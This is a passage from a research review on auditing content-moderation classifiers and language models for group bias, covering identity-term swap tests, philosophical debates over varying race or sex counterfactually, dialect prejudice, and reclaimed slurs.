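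Part of this contrast is built in, because a model that has labelled a sentence harmless will normally give a reason for that label. Comparing missed statements about different groups is more informative. Hy4's reasons matched the first pattern in 73 percent of its misses about women and 60 percent of its misses about immigrants. Wang and Song describe the misses about immigrants differently, as hostility that the model treated as political comment. The first pattern combines denial with personalisation, so the percentages cannot show that personalisation is specific to women. It also includes the phrase "toward a woman" but names no other group, which could inflate the count for women.

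Wang and Song treat the reasons as evidence of the stated criteria, not of the process that produced the label. This caution is necessary because the requested format put the label before the reason, so the reason may justify a label the model had already produced.

The models' other errors also cast doubt on whether they apply the stated criterion. GLM missed "I really am just going to murder that woman", and its stated reason was that the sentence was an exaggeration aimed at an individual. Yet all four models, including GLM, labelled "She should be killed." as hateful, although HateCheck does not count it as hate speech because it targets no protected group. All four models mislabelled the same 26 sentences, compared with about 3 expected by chance, and 24 of the 26 were abuse of individuals or of unprotected targets. If the models accepted sentences because they were aimed at individuals,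 they should have accepted the abuse of individuals among these too.

A model's stated reasons are still useful in an audit. A human moderator who reviews the model's decisions may read these reasons and act on them. They also suggest what to test next. If the stated reason is that a sentence was "personal", an auditor can reword the sentence to be about women in general and see whether the label changes.

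### Adding a definition

The models might have missed abuse of women because their instructions did not identify sex as a protected characteristic. To test this, Wang and Song reran the matched sentences with HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as one.

The excess error for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points for Hy4, from 4.4 to 2.6 for DeepSeek and from 1.6 to 1.5 for GLM. None of these changes was statistically significant, and Wang and Song conclude that the definition does not close the gap. The gaps for Hy4 and DeepSeek remained clearly above zero, but the definition could still have removed almost half of Hy4's gap and nearly all of DeepSeek's. The confidence intervals for the change run from −3.7 to +0.5 points for Hy4 and from −4.1 to +0.5 for DeepSeek.

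The definition had a clearer effect on immigrants, whom it does not list. Hy4's excess error for them rose significantly, from 2.9 to 6.7 points. The model missed 13 statements it had caught before, and its stated reason was that immigrants were not on the list. In Wang and Song's view, models strictly follow a definition's omissions but resist what it includes.

Hy4 may also have applied the policy as written. HateCheck labels attacks on immigrants as hateful, but its definition lists only "national or ethnic origin", which may not cover them. If an operator's policy does not protect immigrants, the difference in labels is warranted, and the excess error measures a mismatch between the benchmark's labels and its definition. An operator who wants to protect immigrants should name them in the policy.

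### Is "women like you" equivalent to "trans people like you"?

Wang and Song's pairs meet two conditions for a valid test. The words around the identity term are identical, and HateCheck gives every version of a template the same label. It is less certain that the versions mean the same thing.

English speakers say "that woman" to point someone out, without necessarily commenting on her sex. A speaker who says "that trans person" adds a detail they didn't need, so a reader is more likely to infer that being trans is the reason for the hostility. Similarly, "women like you" can mean women who behave as you do, while "trans people like you" sounds more like an attack on trans people. HateCheck's definition covers abuse of a group's members only when it targets them "for being a part of that group", which gives some basis for treating the sentences differently.

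HateCheck's annotators confirmed the labels, but two sentences can both count as hateful even if one is a much clearer case. A classifier might then catch only the clearer one.

This explanation cannot account for the whole gap. "Women are just so sickening" is about women in general, and Hy4 missed it while catching the same sentence about every other group. An auditor could measure how much the explanation matters by calculating the excess error separately for templates about a whole group and templates that address or point to someone, but Wang and Song report only the combined figure. Adding "men" as a comparison group would also help, since "that man" is as ordinary a phrase as "that woman".

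The study also has no baseline edits and uses only one term for each group, so the cause could be the word "women" itself rather than the group it names.

### False-positive gaps and the mix of sentences

Comparing groups on different sentences can create a gap that has little to do with the groups. Across all of HateCheck's harmless sentences, GLM wrongly flagged 10.4 percent of those about Black people and no more than 3.6 percent of those about any other group. But 8 of the 13 flagged sentences about Black people contained reclaimed slurs, which Chance and Chang audit separately. HateCheck includes such sentences for only some groups, so its set of sentences about Black people was harder for GLM to classify correctly.

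This is a composition effect, and matching removes it. On the 96 harmless templates that all seven groups share, GLM's excess error for Black people was 3.6 points, with an interval from 0.2 to 7.8. Wang and Song conclude that false-positive gaps largely disappear under matching, but about half of this gap remained. The remaining gap amounts to only three or four sentences and is weak evidence of bias.

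MiniMax wrongly flagged 27 of 173 sentences that quote hate speech to challenge it, at similar rates whichever group the sentence mentioned. This is one of the model's main weaknesses, but excess error does not capture it because the measure is relative.

### Commercial moderation services

*Lost in Moderation* reports tests of five commercial services between March and August 2024: Amazon Comprehend, Google's text moderation service, Microsoft Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation endpoint and Perspective API. The researchers matched each of 34 terms for marginalised groups with a term for a dominant group, such as "women" with "men" and "Muslims" with "Christians". Dixon and colleagues' templates gave them 25,738 pairs of sentences, and real posts from the HateXplain collection gave another 9,190. For each pair, they subtracted the marginalised version's score from the dominant version's,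 so a negative result means the marginalised version scored as more hateful.

Terms for LGBTQIA+ people had the most negative results in every service and both sets of sentences. The choice of term mattered a great deal, with an average of −0.24 for "gay" but −0.05 for the broader LGBTQ+ label. Differences for women and Black people were small. Terms for Latino people usually scored lower than the matching terms for white people. Amazon's service had the largest differences for Muslims and Jews, though only on harmless text, and OpenAI's had the smallest differences overall.

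Some of the pairs are doubtful. The list replaces "trans" with "straight", which switches from gender identity to sexual orientation. It also replaces "latino" with "white man", which adds a word and states the person's sex. In one real post, the swap turned a claim that Jews run the government into the same claim about Christians. Only the original repeats an antisemitic conspiracy theory, so the version about Christians should score lower.

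Such problems are most likely in hateful posts, which supplied 85 percent of the pairs from HateXplain. Among the 4,140 pairs about Muslims, 97 percent came from hateful posts, leaving only about 125 from harmless ones. The researchers report results for harmless and hateful text separately, and the harmless templates are more reliable evidence.

The study also compared groups on unmatched posts, and the results again differed from those of the swap tests. Google's service wrongly flagged many harmless posts about Muslims, but replacing "Muslim" with "Christian" made little difference to its scores. The researchers suggest that other words in those posts caused the false positives.

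It is also possible that Google's service reacted to any mention of religion, which a swap between two religions cannot detect. The study's third experiment, which masked words in wrongly classified sentences to estimate how much each contributed to the score, gives some support for this. For Google's false positives, "christians", "mormon" and "hindu" were among the words that contributed most. Unlike a model's stated reason, masking shows how the output depends on a word.

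### Disagreement between systems

Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, tested whether the moderation endpoints of OpenAI and Mistral, four general language models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3) and Perspective API treat the same sentence alike. They built 958,500 hateful sentences by combining "all" or "some" with one of 125 group terms, a hateful phrase and an optional call to action. The group terms included slurs and names for unprotected groups, such as "woke people". They used smaller sets of positive and neutral sentences to check for false positives.

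The average score for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 for Perspective API to 0.94 for Mistral's endpoint. Some of this difference comes from the systems' different scales, since the endpoints return a confidence score and the researchers asked the language models to rate severity from 1 to 10. Comparing groups within one system avoids that problem. OpenAI's endpoint gave an average of 0.81 to hateful sentences about Christians and 0.42 to the same sentences about "woke people", while Mistral's gave 0.97 and 0.94. A policy that protects religion but not political opinion may justify OpenAI's larger gap.

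The general language models also converted scores into labels differently for different groups. Fasching and Lelkes estimated the score at which each model began to flag sentences about a group. For Mistral Large, this was about 0.4 for Christians and 0.5 for Asians. OpenAI's endpoint began to flag at 0.40 and Mistral's endpoint at 0.63, regardless of the group. An audit that compares only a general language model's scores may therefore miss bias in its labels.

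Most systems scored positive sentences without slurs below 0.02 on average, but Mistral's endpoint and Perspective API averaged about 0.1. Mistral's endpoint gave positive sentences about Ku Klux Klan members more than 0.99, while OpenAI's gave them 0.03. Whether praise for the Klan should score high depends on the moderation policy.

These sentences are better suited to comparing systems than groups. A demand that people "go back to where they came from" makes sense for immigrants but not for women or veterans, and the researchers did not establish the correct label for each sentence. All seven systems received the same text, so a difference in meaning cannot explain why they disagreed. But without correct labels, the study cannot show which systems were wrong.

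Fasching and Lelkes also tried ten prompts, some of which defined hate speech, on 1,000 sentences. Each language model's answers barely changed (agreement was above 0.9, where 1 is perfect). This fits Wang and Song's results for women, which the definition affected only weakly. However, an overall figure can hide a change that affects one group. For example, the 13 extra statements about immigrants that Hy4 missed are less than half a percent of the sentences in that test.

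### Other audits from 2026

No swap test published in 2026 appears to cover Western language models or dedicated moderation models, though several audits from that year compare groups or systems in other ways.

Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, tested eight models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families. All eight were worst at recognising hate aimed at women or Black people. Detection differed by 0.12 in AUC between the best-detected and worst-detected groups, where AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random hateful text above a random harmless one. Each group had different texts, so differences between the texts could explain the gap. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), which compares how language models respond to harmful and harmless requests about different groups, found the weakest protection for disabled people.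 It warns that raw rates can mislead because the toxic and harmless parts of the data contain different proportions of each group.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compares dedicated moderation models with the filters that developers use to clean training data. Three of the four filters agreed only weakly with every moderation model, which extends Fasching and Lelkes's finding to another type of system.

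In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) argue that templates such as HateCheck's are too unlike real posts, and propose a way to estimate group gaps on unmatched real comments with few queries. On a classifier they had deliberately biased, their method needed 144 queries to get within 0.02 of the true gap, compared with 5,956 for ordinary sampling. This makes frequent audits easier, but the estimate still includes any difference in how hard the groups' comments are to classify.

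The 2025 results may already be out of date, so frequent audits are useful. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) found unannounced changes in what commercial models refuse to write. For example, GPT-4.1's refusals of content about Israel rose substantially in August 2025.

### Findings that recur across designs

The table compares the three main studies.

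| Finding | Wang and Song | *Lost in Moderation* | Fasching and Lelkes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems differ widely from one another | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A gap on unmatched text shrinks after matching | Yes, for GLM and Black people | Yes, for Google and Muslims | Not tested |
| Women get less protection | Yes, compared with six other groups | No, compared with men | No correct labels to test against |
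| Harmless text about gay people scores higher | Mainly a problem with slurs and similar words | Yes, in all five services | Most systems gave positive text low scores |

The two studies made different comparisons, so their seemingly contradictory results for women could both be correct. In *Lost in Moderation*, terms for women scored slightly higher than terms for men. Wang and Song compared women with six other groups but did not include men. Both results would occur if a classifier scored attacks on women above attacks on men but below attacks on the other six groups. Testing all eight groups on the same templates would show whether this happens.

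In the unmatched part of *Lost in Moderation*, the services were more accurate on text about women than on text about any other group, the opposite of what Debevc and colleagues found. Differences in the texts, the systems or both may explain the disagreement.

The higher scores for harmless text about gay people match what Dixon and Garg found in older trained classifiers. The language models Wang and Song tested may not have this problem, but their test was less sensitive to it because it used only 96 harmless templates and recorded labels rather than scores. It would therefore miss any rise in score too small to change a label.

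Hy4 missed more statements when the definition omitted immigrants, but this result comes from one model in one study. The strongest contrast in stated reasons, found in 22 of 30 templates, also comes from one model in one study. MiniMax missed only two comparable statements about women and showed no contrast in either.

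## Can group identity be varied while everything else is held fixed?

Matched-pair reasoning assumes that two applicants, or two sentences, can differ in group and in nothing else that matters. The objections so far have been practical, such as that a name may also suggest social class. Some legal scholars and philosophers argue that the assumption would fail even in a perfect experiment, because a social group is not a feature that a researcher can change on its own.

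### The argument against a race-only difference

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), a legal scholar and sociologist, gives the fullest version of this argument in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*. The title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which the comedian Eddie Murphy puts on white make-up and goes around New York. A shopkeeper gives him a free newspaper, and a bank lends him $50,000 without asking for identification. The sketch looks like an ideal paired test because the same man plays both testers.

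Kohler-Hausmann starts from social constructivism about race. On this view, racial categories do not reflect biological divisions but grew out of historical practices such as slavery, immigration law and segregation. Her argument can be set out in six steps:

1. To isolate the effect of race, a researcher must change an applicant's race and leave everything else that matters to the decision the same.
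2. Race is not a physical trait like freckles. It consists of social meanings and relations, and skin colour or a name is only a sign of it.
3. Those meanings affect how people interpret an applicant's other features. For example, an employer may assume that a Black applicant's high school diploma comes from a worse school.
4. Changing the sign of race therefore changes what the rest of the application means, so identical résumés do not make two applicants identical apart from race.
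5. A researcher could try to cancel these differences, for instance by giving the Black applicant a diploma from a well-known, mostly white school. If the researcher cancelled all of them, only the bare sign would remain, such as a skin colour with no meaning attached.
6. A bare sign is not race, so there is no effect of race alone for an experiment to measure.

Economists would call the assumption about the diploma statistical discrimination and distinguish it from taste discrimination. Kohler-Hausmann doubts that the two can be separated. People can dislike freckles just for how they look, but in her view a dislike of the signs of Blackness draws on everything those signs have come to mean. If she is right, beliefs about schooling or class are part of perceiving someone as Black, so no name can satisfy information equivalence.

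The argument depends most on the second step. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this "thick" constructivism from a "thin" kind, which holds that race consists only of appearance and ancestry, although society makes them important. A thin constructivist can agree that race affects how employers read a résumé and still speak of the effect of race alone.

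Kohler-Hausmann thinks paired tests can be evidence of discrimination. In her view, they persuade people because most people believe that Black and white applicants with the same qualifications deserve the same treatment, not because the experiment has isolated race. An experiment might show that employers avoid people with freckles, but this would not be the kind of wrong civil rights laws exist to prevent. She also imagines a man and a woman with identical résumés who apply for jobs wearing identical skirts. If the man gets fewer offers, whether this is sex discrimination depends on what employers may fairly expect men and women to wear.

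### What a test has to assume

The same dispute arises over sex. In the 1970s, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44 percent of the men who applied to its graduate programmes and 35 percent of the women. The gap disappeared within departments. It arose because women more often applied to departments that were harder to get into. The computer scientist Judea Pearl analyses the case with a diagram in which one path runs directly from sex to admission and another runs through the choice of department. He treats the direct path as discrimination.

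In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) object that such diagrams require modularity, the assumption that each arrow represents a separate mechanism that could change while the others stayed the same. This assumption treats sex as a bodily trait that causes social patterns but is separate from them. They argue that many of these patterns are part of what sex is as a social status. If women's concentration in certain fields is one of these patterns, holding the choice of department fixed removes part of sex itself.

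In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) apply the argument to how decision-makers perceive people's actions. They imagine an anthropologist in a society that believes in witches, who shows people a woman waving a stick and moving her lips. People see a witch casting a spell if the woman has warts and a pointed hat, but someone talking to herself if she has no warts and a flat hat. Changing the woman's status therefore also changes the action they see, though the anthropologist may think she has kept it the same. As a real parallel, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann cite the psychologists Kunda and Thagard (1996), who found that people were more likely to see a push as violent if they thought a Black person had done it.

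Making two people alike in one respect can therefore make them different in another. Suppose a prosecutor reads about two arrests in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn, one of a Black man and one of a white man. The prosecutor may find the location unremarkable for the Black man and surprising for the white man. If the researcher instead gives each man a location typical of his group, the locations differ. Researchers cannot use statistics to determine which kind of similarity matters.

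Hu and Kohler-Hausmann conclude that any test of discrimination needs both a theory of what the group is and a norm for treating its members fairly. They illustrate this with a 2022 study in which Gaebler and colleagues found that prosecutors charged Black and white people with similar arrest charges and records at similar rates. Gaebler and colleagues inferred that race had a limited effect. That inference requires the norm that equal records deserve equal treatment. Someone might reject the norm because police arrest Black people more readily, so a previous arrest reveals less about a Black person's conduct. On that view, a fair prosecutor would give a Black person's previous arrest less weight, and equal charging rates would not show that prosecutors were fair.

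### Changing the signal instead of the person

One reply is to change what the decision-maker perceives instead of changing the applicant. Nobody can assign people a race at random, and most facts about a person come after birth, so a researcher who controls for schooling may remove part of the effect of race. Greiner and Rubin (2011) avoid both problems in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics* by defining the treatment as perceived race. According to Greiner in *Timing Is Everything*, the natural starting point is the moment when the decision-maker first perceives the trait. Anything earlier, such as the applicant's schooling, is background. This limits the question to how one employer treated one applicant and leaves out how other people treated that applicant earlier.

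This is a good description of a correspondence study. Kohler-Hausmann objects that the design only moves the problem into the employer's mind, because employers do not perceive a neutral applicant and then add a race. She may be right that race cannot be isolated from its associations, but an experiment does not have to isolate it. Assigning names at random measures the effect of everything a name brings to mind, including any lower value the employer places on the same diploma. This total effect is well defined even if nobody can divide it into racial and non-racial parts. Randomisation does not answer whether all of it should count as an effect of race.

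Like Kohler-Hausmann, Sen and Wasow (2016) accept in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'* that race is socially constructed, but they draw the opposite conclusion. If race is a bundle of elements, such as name, dialect and neighbourhood, a researcher can change one element and measure what happens. Kohler-Hausmann replies that each element has its effects only because of the others, so the others may not stay the same when one changes. This is a serious problem for predicting the effects of a large social reform, but less so for a small experiment, because sending out a few thousand résumés will not change what the name "Jamal" means to Americans.

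The philosopher Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, thinks that the bundle also leaves out the name's role as a signal of race. Bertrand and Mullainathan chose the name that replaced "Lakisha" because employers would associate it with white people. Weinberger argues that a signal is different from the thing it signals, and he compares race to the authenticity of a painting. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original to see how the price changes, but a researcher can change what buyers are told about the painting. Although the high value of originals is a social convention, being an original is still different from having a certificate.

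Weinberger also responds to Kohler-Hausmann's example of a society in which Royals wear purple capes and everyone else steps off the pavement to let them pass. She argues that an anthropologist who studied the effect of capes would miss the point, because people defer to the rank and not to the cape. Weinberger agrees, but says that lending a commoner a cape would still be a good test of whether commoners get worse treatment on pavements. It would not explain why the society has ranks or show whether they are unjust. He adds that the law needs some causal test, since otherwise nobody could distinguish an employer who rejects a candidate because of race from one who simply dislikes that candidate.

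Weinberger concedes that the method works only when the researcher can isolate a few signals. After the first presidential debate of 2016, academics restaged it with a man playing Hillary Clinton and a woman playing Donald Trump, both copying the candidates' words and gestures. Many in the audience liked the male Clinton less than the original and wondered why he smiled so much. This doesn't show that Clinton's sex had not hurt her, because people judge a smiling man differently from a smiling woman. A fairer test might have the man smile less, and perhaps also change his tone of voice and posture. Weinberger accepts that when the list of changes has no clear end, the effect of gender has no clear meaning. He also says that his method cannot determine where race ends and class begins.

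It is relatively easy to vary group identity while holding everything else fixed by changing the name on a résumé. It is much harder in an in-person interview, which gives correspondence studies another advantage over in-person tests.

### Choosing what to change

Mossé and colleagues try to show that race can be a cause even if names, schools and neighbourhoods partly constitute it. They compare race to the colour red. If a bird has learned to peck at anything red, it will peck at crimson and scarlet objects. Redness then causes the pecking, even though every red object is some particular shade. Similarly, race can be a cause if different ways of changing it have roughly the same effect.

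Changing "Greg" to "Jamal" and changing "Harvard" to "Howard", a historically Black university, both suggest a different race, but employers may react differently to the two changes. Whether they do is partly an empirical question. Kline and colleagues found that contact rates for the Black names clustered around a single value, which suggests that employers react similarly to different Black first names, but names are only one of the elements that can signal race.

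Even if race or sex can be a cause, someone has to choose which comparison to make, and the choice can decide a case. *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020) concerned an employer who had fired a man for being gay. The Supreme Court's majority held fixed the sex he was attracted to, comparing him with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would have kept, and found sex discrimination. The dissenting justices held his sexual orientation fixed, comparing him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired.

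Mossé and colleagues add that a researcher may have good reason to hold part of a group identity fixed. A researcher who regards clothing as part of gender could still send a man and a woman to interviews, both in skirts, to find out how employers treat men who break the dress code.

### Does replacing a word avoid the problem?

Garg and colleagues argue that their swap tests avoid the constructivist objection. The tests change words in a text "rather than the actual identities of individuals", so the intervention is well defined. This is correct as a claim about the edit. Editing the text doesn't require changing anyone's life history, and the change in the score is the effect of the edit.

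Changing "Greg" to "Jamal" on a résumé and swapping an identity term in a sentence are both exact edits that alter nobody's identity. Kohler-Hausmann's objection concerns what the effect of the edit means, not whether researchers can make it, so it applies to both. Language models interpret each word in the context of the others, so the phrase "like you" may affect a model's output differently after "women" than after "trans people".

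An auditor who calls the effect "group bias" has to decide which of the term's associations belong to the group and which are confounders. Suppose a classifier gives "My neighbours are Muslims" a toxicity score of 0.40 and "My neighbours are Christians" a score of 0.10. Both sentences are harmless, so a difference in their correct labels can't justify the gap. The developer finds that "Muslims" appears in hostile comments far more often than "Christians" does, and about as often as "politicians". "My neighbours are politicians" scores 0.38.

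| Theory of the group | Association with hostile comments | Gap due to the group | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin: Muslims are people who follow a certain religion | A confounder, which the comparison with "politicians" removes | 0.02 | The classifier overreacts to any word that is common in abuse, with little bias against Muslims |
| Thick: being a frequent target of hostility is part of Muslims' position in society | Part of the group | 0.30 | The classifier is biased against Muslims |

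Someone who holds the thin view would match identity terms by how often they appear in abuse before comparing their scores. A proponent of the thick view would object that this matching removes part of what the test should measure, just as giving two arrested men the same location removes one difference and creates another. Running the classifier again would not settle the disagreement, because both sides already agree on the scores.

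Proponents of the thin and thick views also agree that the classifier is wrong about the sentence and that people who write about Muslims are harmed by the error. An auditor can therefore report the excess of wrongly flagged sentences without taking a side. The theory of the group matters more when the developer chooses a remedy. On the thin view, the developer should correct the scores of all words that are common in abuse, including "politicians". On the thick view, the developer has a special reason to correct the scores of terms for Muslims and similar groups. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann ask researchers to state such assumptions, and an auditor can do so by listing the associations that the test controls for and explaining why it controls for them.

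The missed abuse of women in Wang and Song's test raises the same question. Suppose Hy4 Preview missed equally many attacks on men. An auditor who thought the model missed the abuse because phrases such as "that woman" are ordinary would conclude that it had no particular bias against women. Someone else might think that dismissing hostility towards women as a private quarrel is part of how society treats women, and would still count the whole gap between women and the other groups as bias.

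## Do swap tests measure the treatment of speakers or of the groups mentioned?

In a résumé test, the name identifies the applicant, who is also the person who gets or misses the callback. A swap test changes the group a post mentions, but the person who loses the post if it is removed is its author, who may not belong to that group. If a classifier wrongly flags posts because they contain the word "Muslims", a Christian who writes in defence of Muslims is affected too. *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification* (2020) makes a similar distinction for gender, separating the person a text is about, the person it addresses and the person speaking. The identity term describes the author only in sentences such as "I am a gay man".

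An auditor might want to use a swap test to support any of three claims.

| Claim | Who is harmed | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier removes too much speech about a group | Anyone who writes about the group | Swaps in harmless sentences |
| The classifier protects a group too little from abuse | The people whom the abuse targets | Swaps in hateful sentences |
| The classifier treats a group's members more harshly as authors | Members of the group who post | Swaps plus data on who writes what, or a test that varies the author |

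A well-built swap test can support the first two claims directly. For example, the missed abuse of women in Wang and Song's study is evidence for the second. The third claim also requires evidence that members of the group write the affected kind of post more often than other people do.

Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 10 percent of harmless posts that mention Muslims and 2 percent of other harmless posts. Suppose also that Muslims mention Muslims in 20 percent of their posts, and other users do so in 2 percent of theirs. The classifier then wrongly flags 3.6 percent of Muslims' harmless posts and about 2.2 percent of everyone else's. The error rate differs by 8 percentage points between posts that mention Muslims and posts that don't, but by only 1.4 points between Muslim and non-Muslim users. If Muslims make up 2 percent of users and post as often as others, non-Muslims write about five-sixths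 of the wrongly flagged posts that mention Muslims.

A classifier can also treat a group's members more harshly without reacting to identity terms at all, because of how they write.

### Dialect

The best-known evidence concerns African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak. Sap and colleagues (2019) found that features of this dialect were correlated with toxicity labels in widely used hate speech datasets, and that classifiers trained on these datasets learned the correlation. Tweets in the dialect were up to twice as likely to be labelled "offensive", and so were tweets by people who identified themselves as African American. The second comparison is between authors, so it bears directly on the third claim. Annotators who were told a tweet's likely dialect were less likely to call it offensive. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston,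 2026) reviews this work.

Later tests have found similar problems. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, reports that a popular toxicity classifier, toxic-bert, scored text in African American English 1.8 times as high on average as text in standard American English. The two samples contained different texts, so differences in subject matter may explain part of the gap. *Not Safe for All* (2026) uses five English dialects to test the filters that block harmful requests to image generators. Overall, the filters were both more restrictive and less protective for dialect speakers, though Indian English made almost no difference. Typing errors that altered the text by a similar amount did not explain the result, so a general sensitivity to unusual spelling is an unlikely cause.

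The result can also depend on how the author's group is signalled. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, studied how often two chatbots refused requests on sensitive topics. Refusals rose when users said they were Black, but fell almost to zero when the instruction was in African American English. The dialect version was a single sentence that began "Yo, I'ma need some help", which is much more casual than the standard version, so the tone may have mattered as much as the dialect. Refusing a request is also a different task from moderating a post.

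Authors may also write in different languages. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open moderation systems in eleven languages on harmful sentences and harmless ones that resemble them. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse than an individual native speaker at telling the two apart. Swapping identity terms in English sentences would not reveal this gap.

### Matched-guise tests

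The matched-guise test, a paired design from sociolinguistics, varies the speaker. People listen to recordings in two languages or dialects and judge the speakers' character. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted the test for language models in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy". They put each version into prompts that never mentioned race, such as "A person who says … tends to be", and compared the probabilities of next words like "lazy" or "intelligent".

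The models associated African American English with words such as "dirty", "lazy" and "stupid". When the researchers asked about African Americans directly, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave only positive descriptions. In invented criminal trials where the only evidence was a statement by the defendant, the models chose to convict in 68.7 percent of cases when the statement was in African American English and 62.1 percent when it was in standard English. For defendants who had committed murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7 percent of cases for African American English and 22.8 percent for standard English. All the models are several generations old.

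This design is closer to a résumé test than an identity-term swap is, because the group belongs to the person being judged. But it meets the other pairing conditions less neatly:

- **Same meaning.** A translation changes many words at once and may alter the tone. In a moderation test, a translation that softened an insult could also change the label the post deserves.
- **Same kind of text.** Every pair started as a tweet in African American English, so the standard version is always the translation. A model might react to differences between original and translated text.
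- **Information equivalence.** Dialect suggests more than race. Hofmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which listeners thought a Black speaker giving an alibi was more working-class and less educated when he used African American English. A name can suggest class in the same way.

Hofmann and colleagues addressed some of these problems. They repeated the test with 2,000 unrelated, untranslated tweets in each dialect and got broadly consistent results, so translation is unlikely to be the main cause. They also tested eight features of the dialect separately, such as "finna" for "about to" and "ain't" as a general negative. Each triggered the stereotypes, some much more strongly than others. Further checks suggested that neither a general bias against dialects nor a bias against any departure from standard English could explain the results. These checks serve the same purpose as baseline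 edits, which audits of content moderation generally lack.

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) finds more bias when a model is given both versions of a tweet together than when it rates the same kind of tweets separately. Moderation systems normally judge one post at a time, so separate ratings are the better guide to how they treat authors.

An auditor could test how a moderation classifier treats people who write in African American English by sending it Hofmann and colleagues' pairs and comparing the flags. To draw a conclusion about Black users, the auditor would also need to know how many of them write this way online and how many other people do.

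### Reclaimed slurs

In dialect tests, both versions of a post should usually get the same label. Reclaimed slurs are harder because the right label can depend on who wrote the post. Members of a group sometimes use a slur against them to express pride or affection, while an outsider who uses it may be attacking them. Sabadin and colleagues report that the four classifiers first tested on HateCheck correctly labeled only about 18 to 40 percent of its harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs, but almost all of those with harmless swearing.

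In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) ran a paired test that changed the supposed author of a post but not its text. They built a collection of 300 social media posts, of which a third contain the n-word, a third a homophobic slur (the f-word) and a third a misogynistic one (the b-word). For each slur, six to nine members of the relevant community labelled the posts twice, first supposing that the author belonged to the group and then that the author did not. Each time, they said whether they would want a moderation system to report the post as hate speech.

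The table compares the annotators' answers with Perspective API's score for attacks on identity. The middle columns give the average difference between that score and the share of annotators who wanted the post reported. The last column shows how much annotators agreed on whether the slur was reclaimed, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Slur | Difference if the author is in the group | Difference if the author is an outsider | Agreement among annotators |
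|---|---|---|---|
| N-word | 0.42 | 0.14 | −0.03 |
| F-word | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| B-word | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.21 |

For posts containing the n-word, Perspective API's scores matched the annotators' views much more closely when the author was an outsider. All of these posts scored at least 0.40. A classifier that sees only the text must give identical posts the same score, whoever wrote them. When the correct score depends on the author, it will therefore be wrong about one of them, and more training on the same kind of data cannot fix this.

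Chance and Chang later used the collection to test eight other systems alongside Perspective API. Four are moderation models (OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, LlamaGuard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard) and four are general language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and WildChat). They compared each system's answer, "reclaimed" or "derogatory", with the annotators' majority view. Agreement across all three slurs ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is the level expected by chance. For the n-word, only Llama 3 scored above zero, at 0.04. About 59 percent of the posts were reclaimed, so always answering "reclaimed" would have been right more often than almost all of the systems were. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post, though its developers designed it for chatbot requests, not social media.

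Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use helped some models and made others worse. ShieldGemma improved most, but mainly because it became less likely to flag anything. The average probability of a violation that it assigned fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones.

Chance and Chang conclude that all the systems fail most on language reclaimed within Black communities, but two problems weaken the evidence for this ranking. The annotators agreed with each other least about the n-word and most about the b-word, and the systems' agreement with the annotators followed the same order. If annotators agree no more than chance would predict, their majority view is mostly noise, and even an excellent system could not match it reliably. The annotators also assumed that the author belonged to the group when they judged reclamation, whereas the basic prompt included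 no information about the author. Perspective API's high scores for every post containing the n-word are better evidence of a problem, because they do not depend on a majority label.

Chance and Chang expect similar failures wherever the meaning depends on "knowledge about the speaker that the text does not contain", as with mock insults between friends. Sabadin and colleagues give the example of "don't tell your mum about our chats". The message is alarming if an adult stranger sends it to a 13-year-old, but harmless if an older sibling sends it about a surprise present.

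An auditor could tell a moderation model who wrote a post and see whether the label changes. But equal treatment would not always be the right benchmark, because many annotators wanted the same post reported when an outsider wrote it but not when a member of the group it mentioned did. A platform that followed their judgement would need to know its users' race or sexuality, which many users would not want to disclose.

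### Templates and real comments

Templates hold the context fixed, but people write about different groups in different contexts. Garg and colleagues show that a classifier can therefore pass one kind of fairness test and fail another. They consider two identity terms that never appear in the same contexts, as would happen if every real comment about Muslims were about headscarves and every real comment about Christians were about Christmas. The table shows two possible classifiers.

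| Classifier | Error rates on real comments | Swap test |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on all real comments, but wrong when "Muslims" appears with Christmas or "Christians" with headscarves | Equal for both groups | Fails |
| Ignores the identity term, and is correct about Christmas but wrong about headscarves | Higher for Muslims | Passes |

The first classifier harms nobody until people start writing the unusual combinations. The second already makes more mistakes in discussions about Muslims, which a swap test would not detect.

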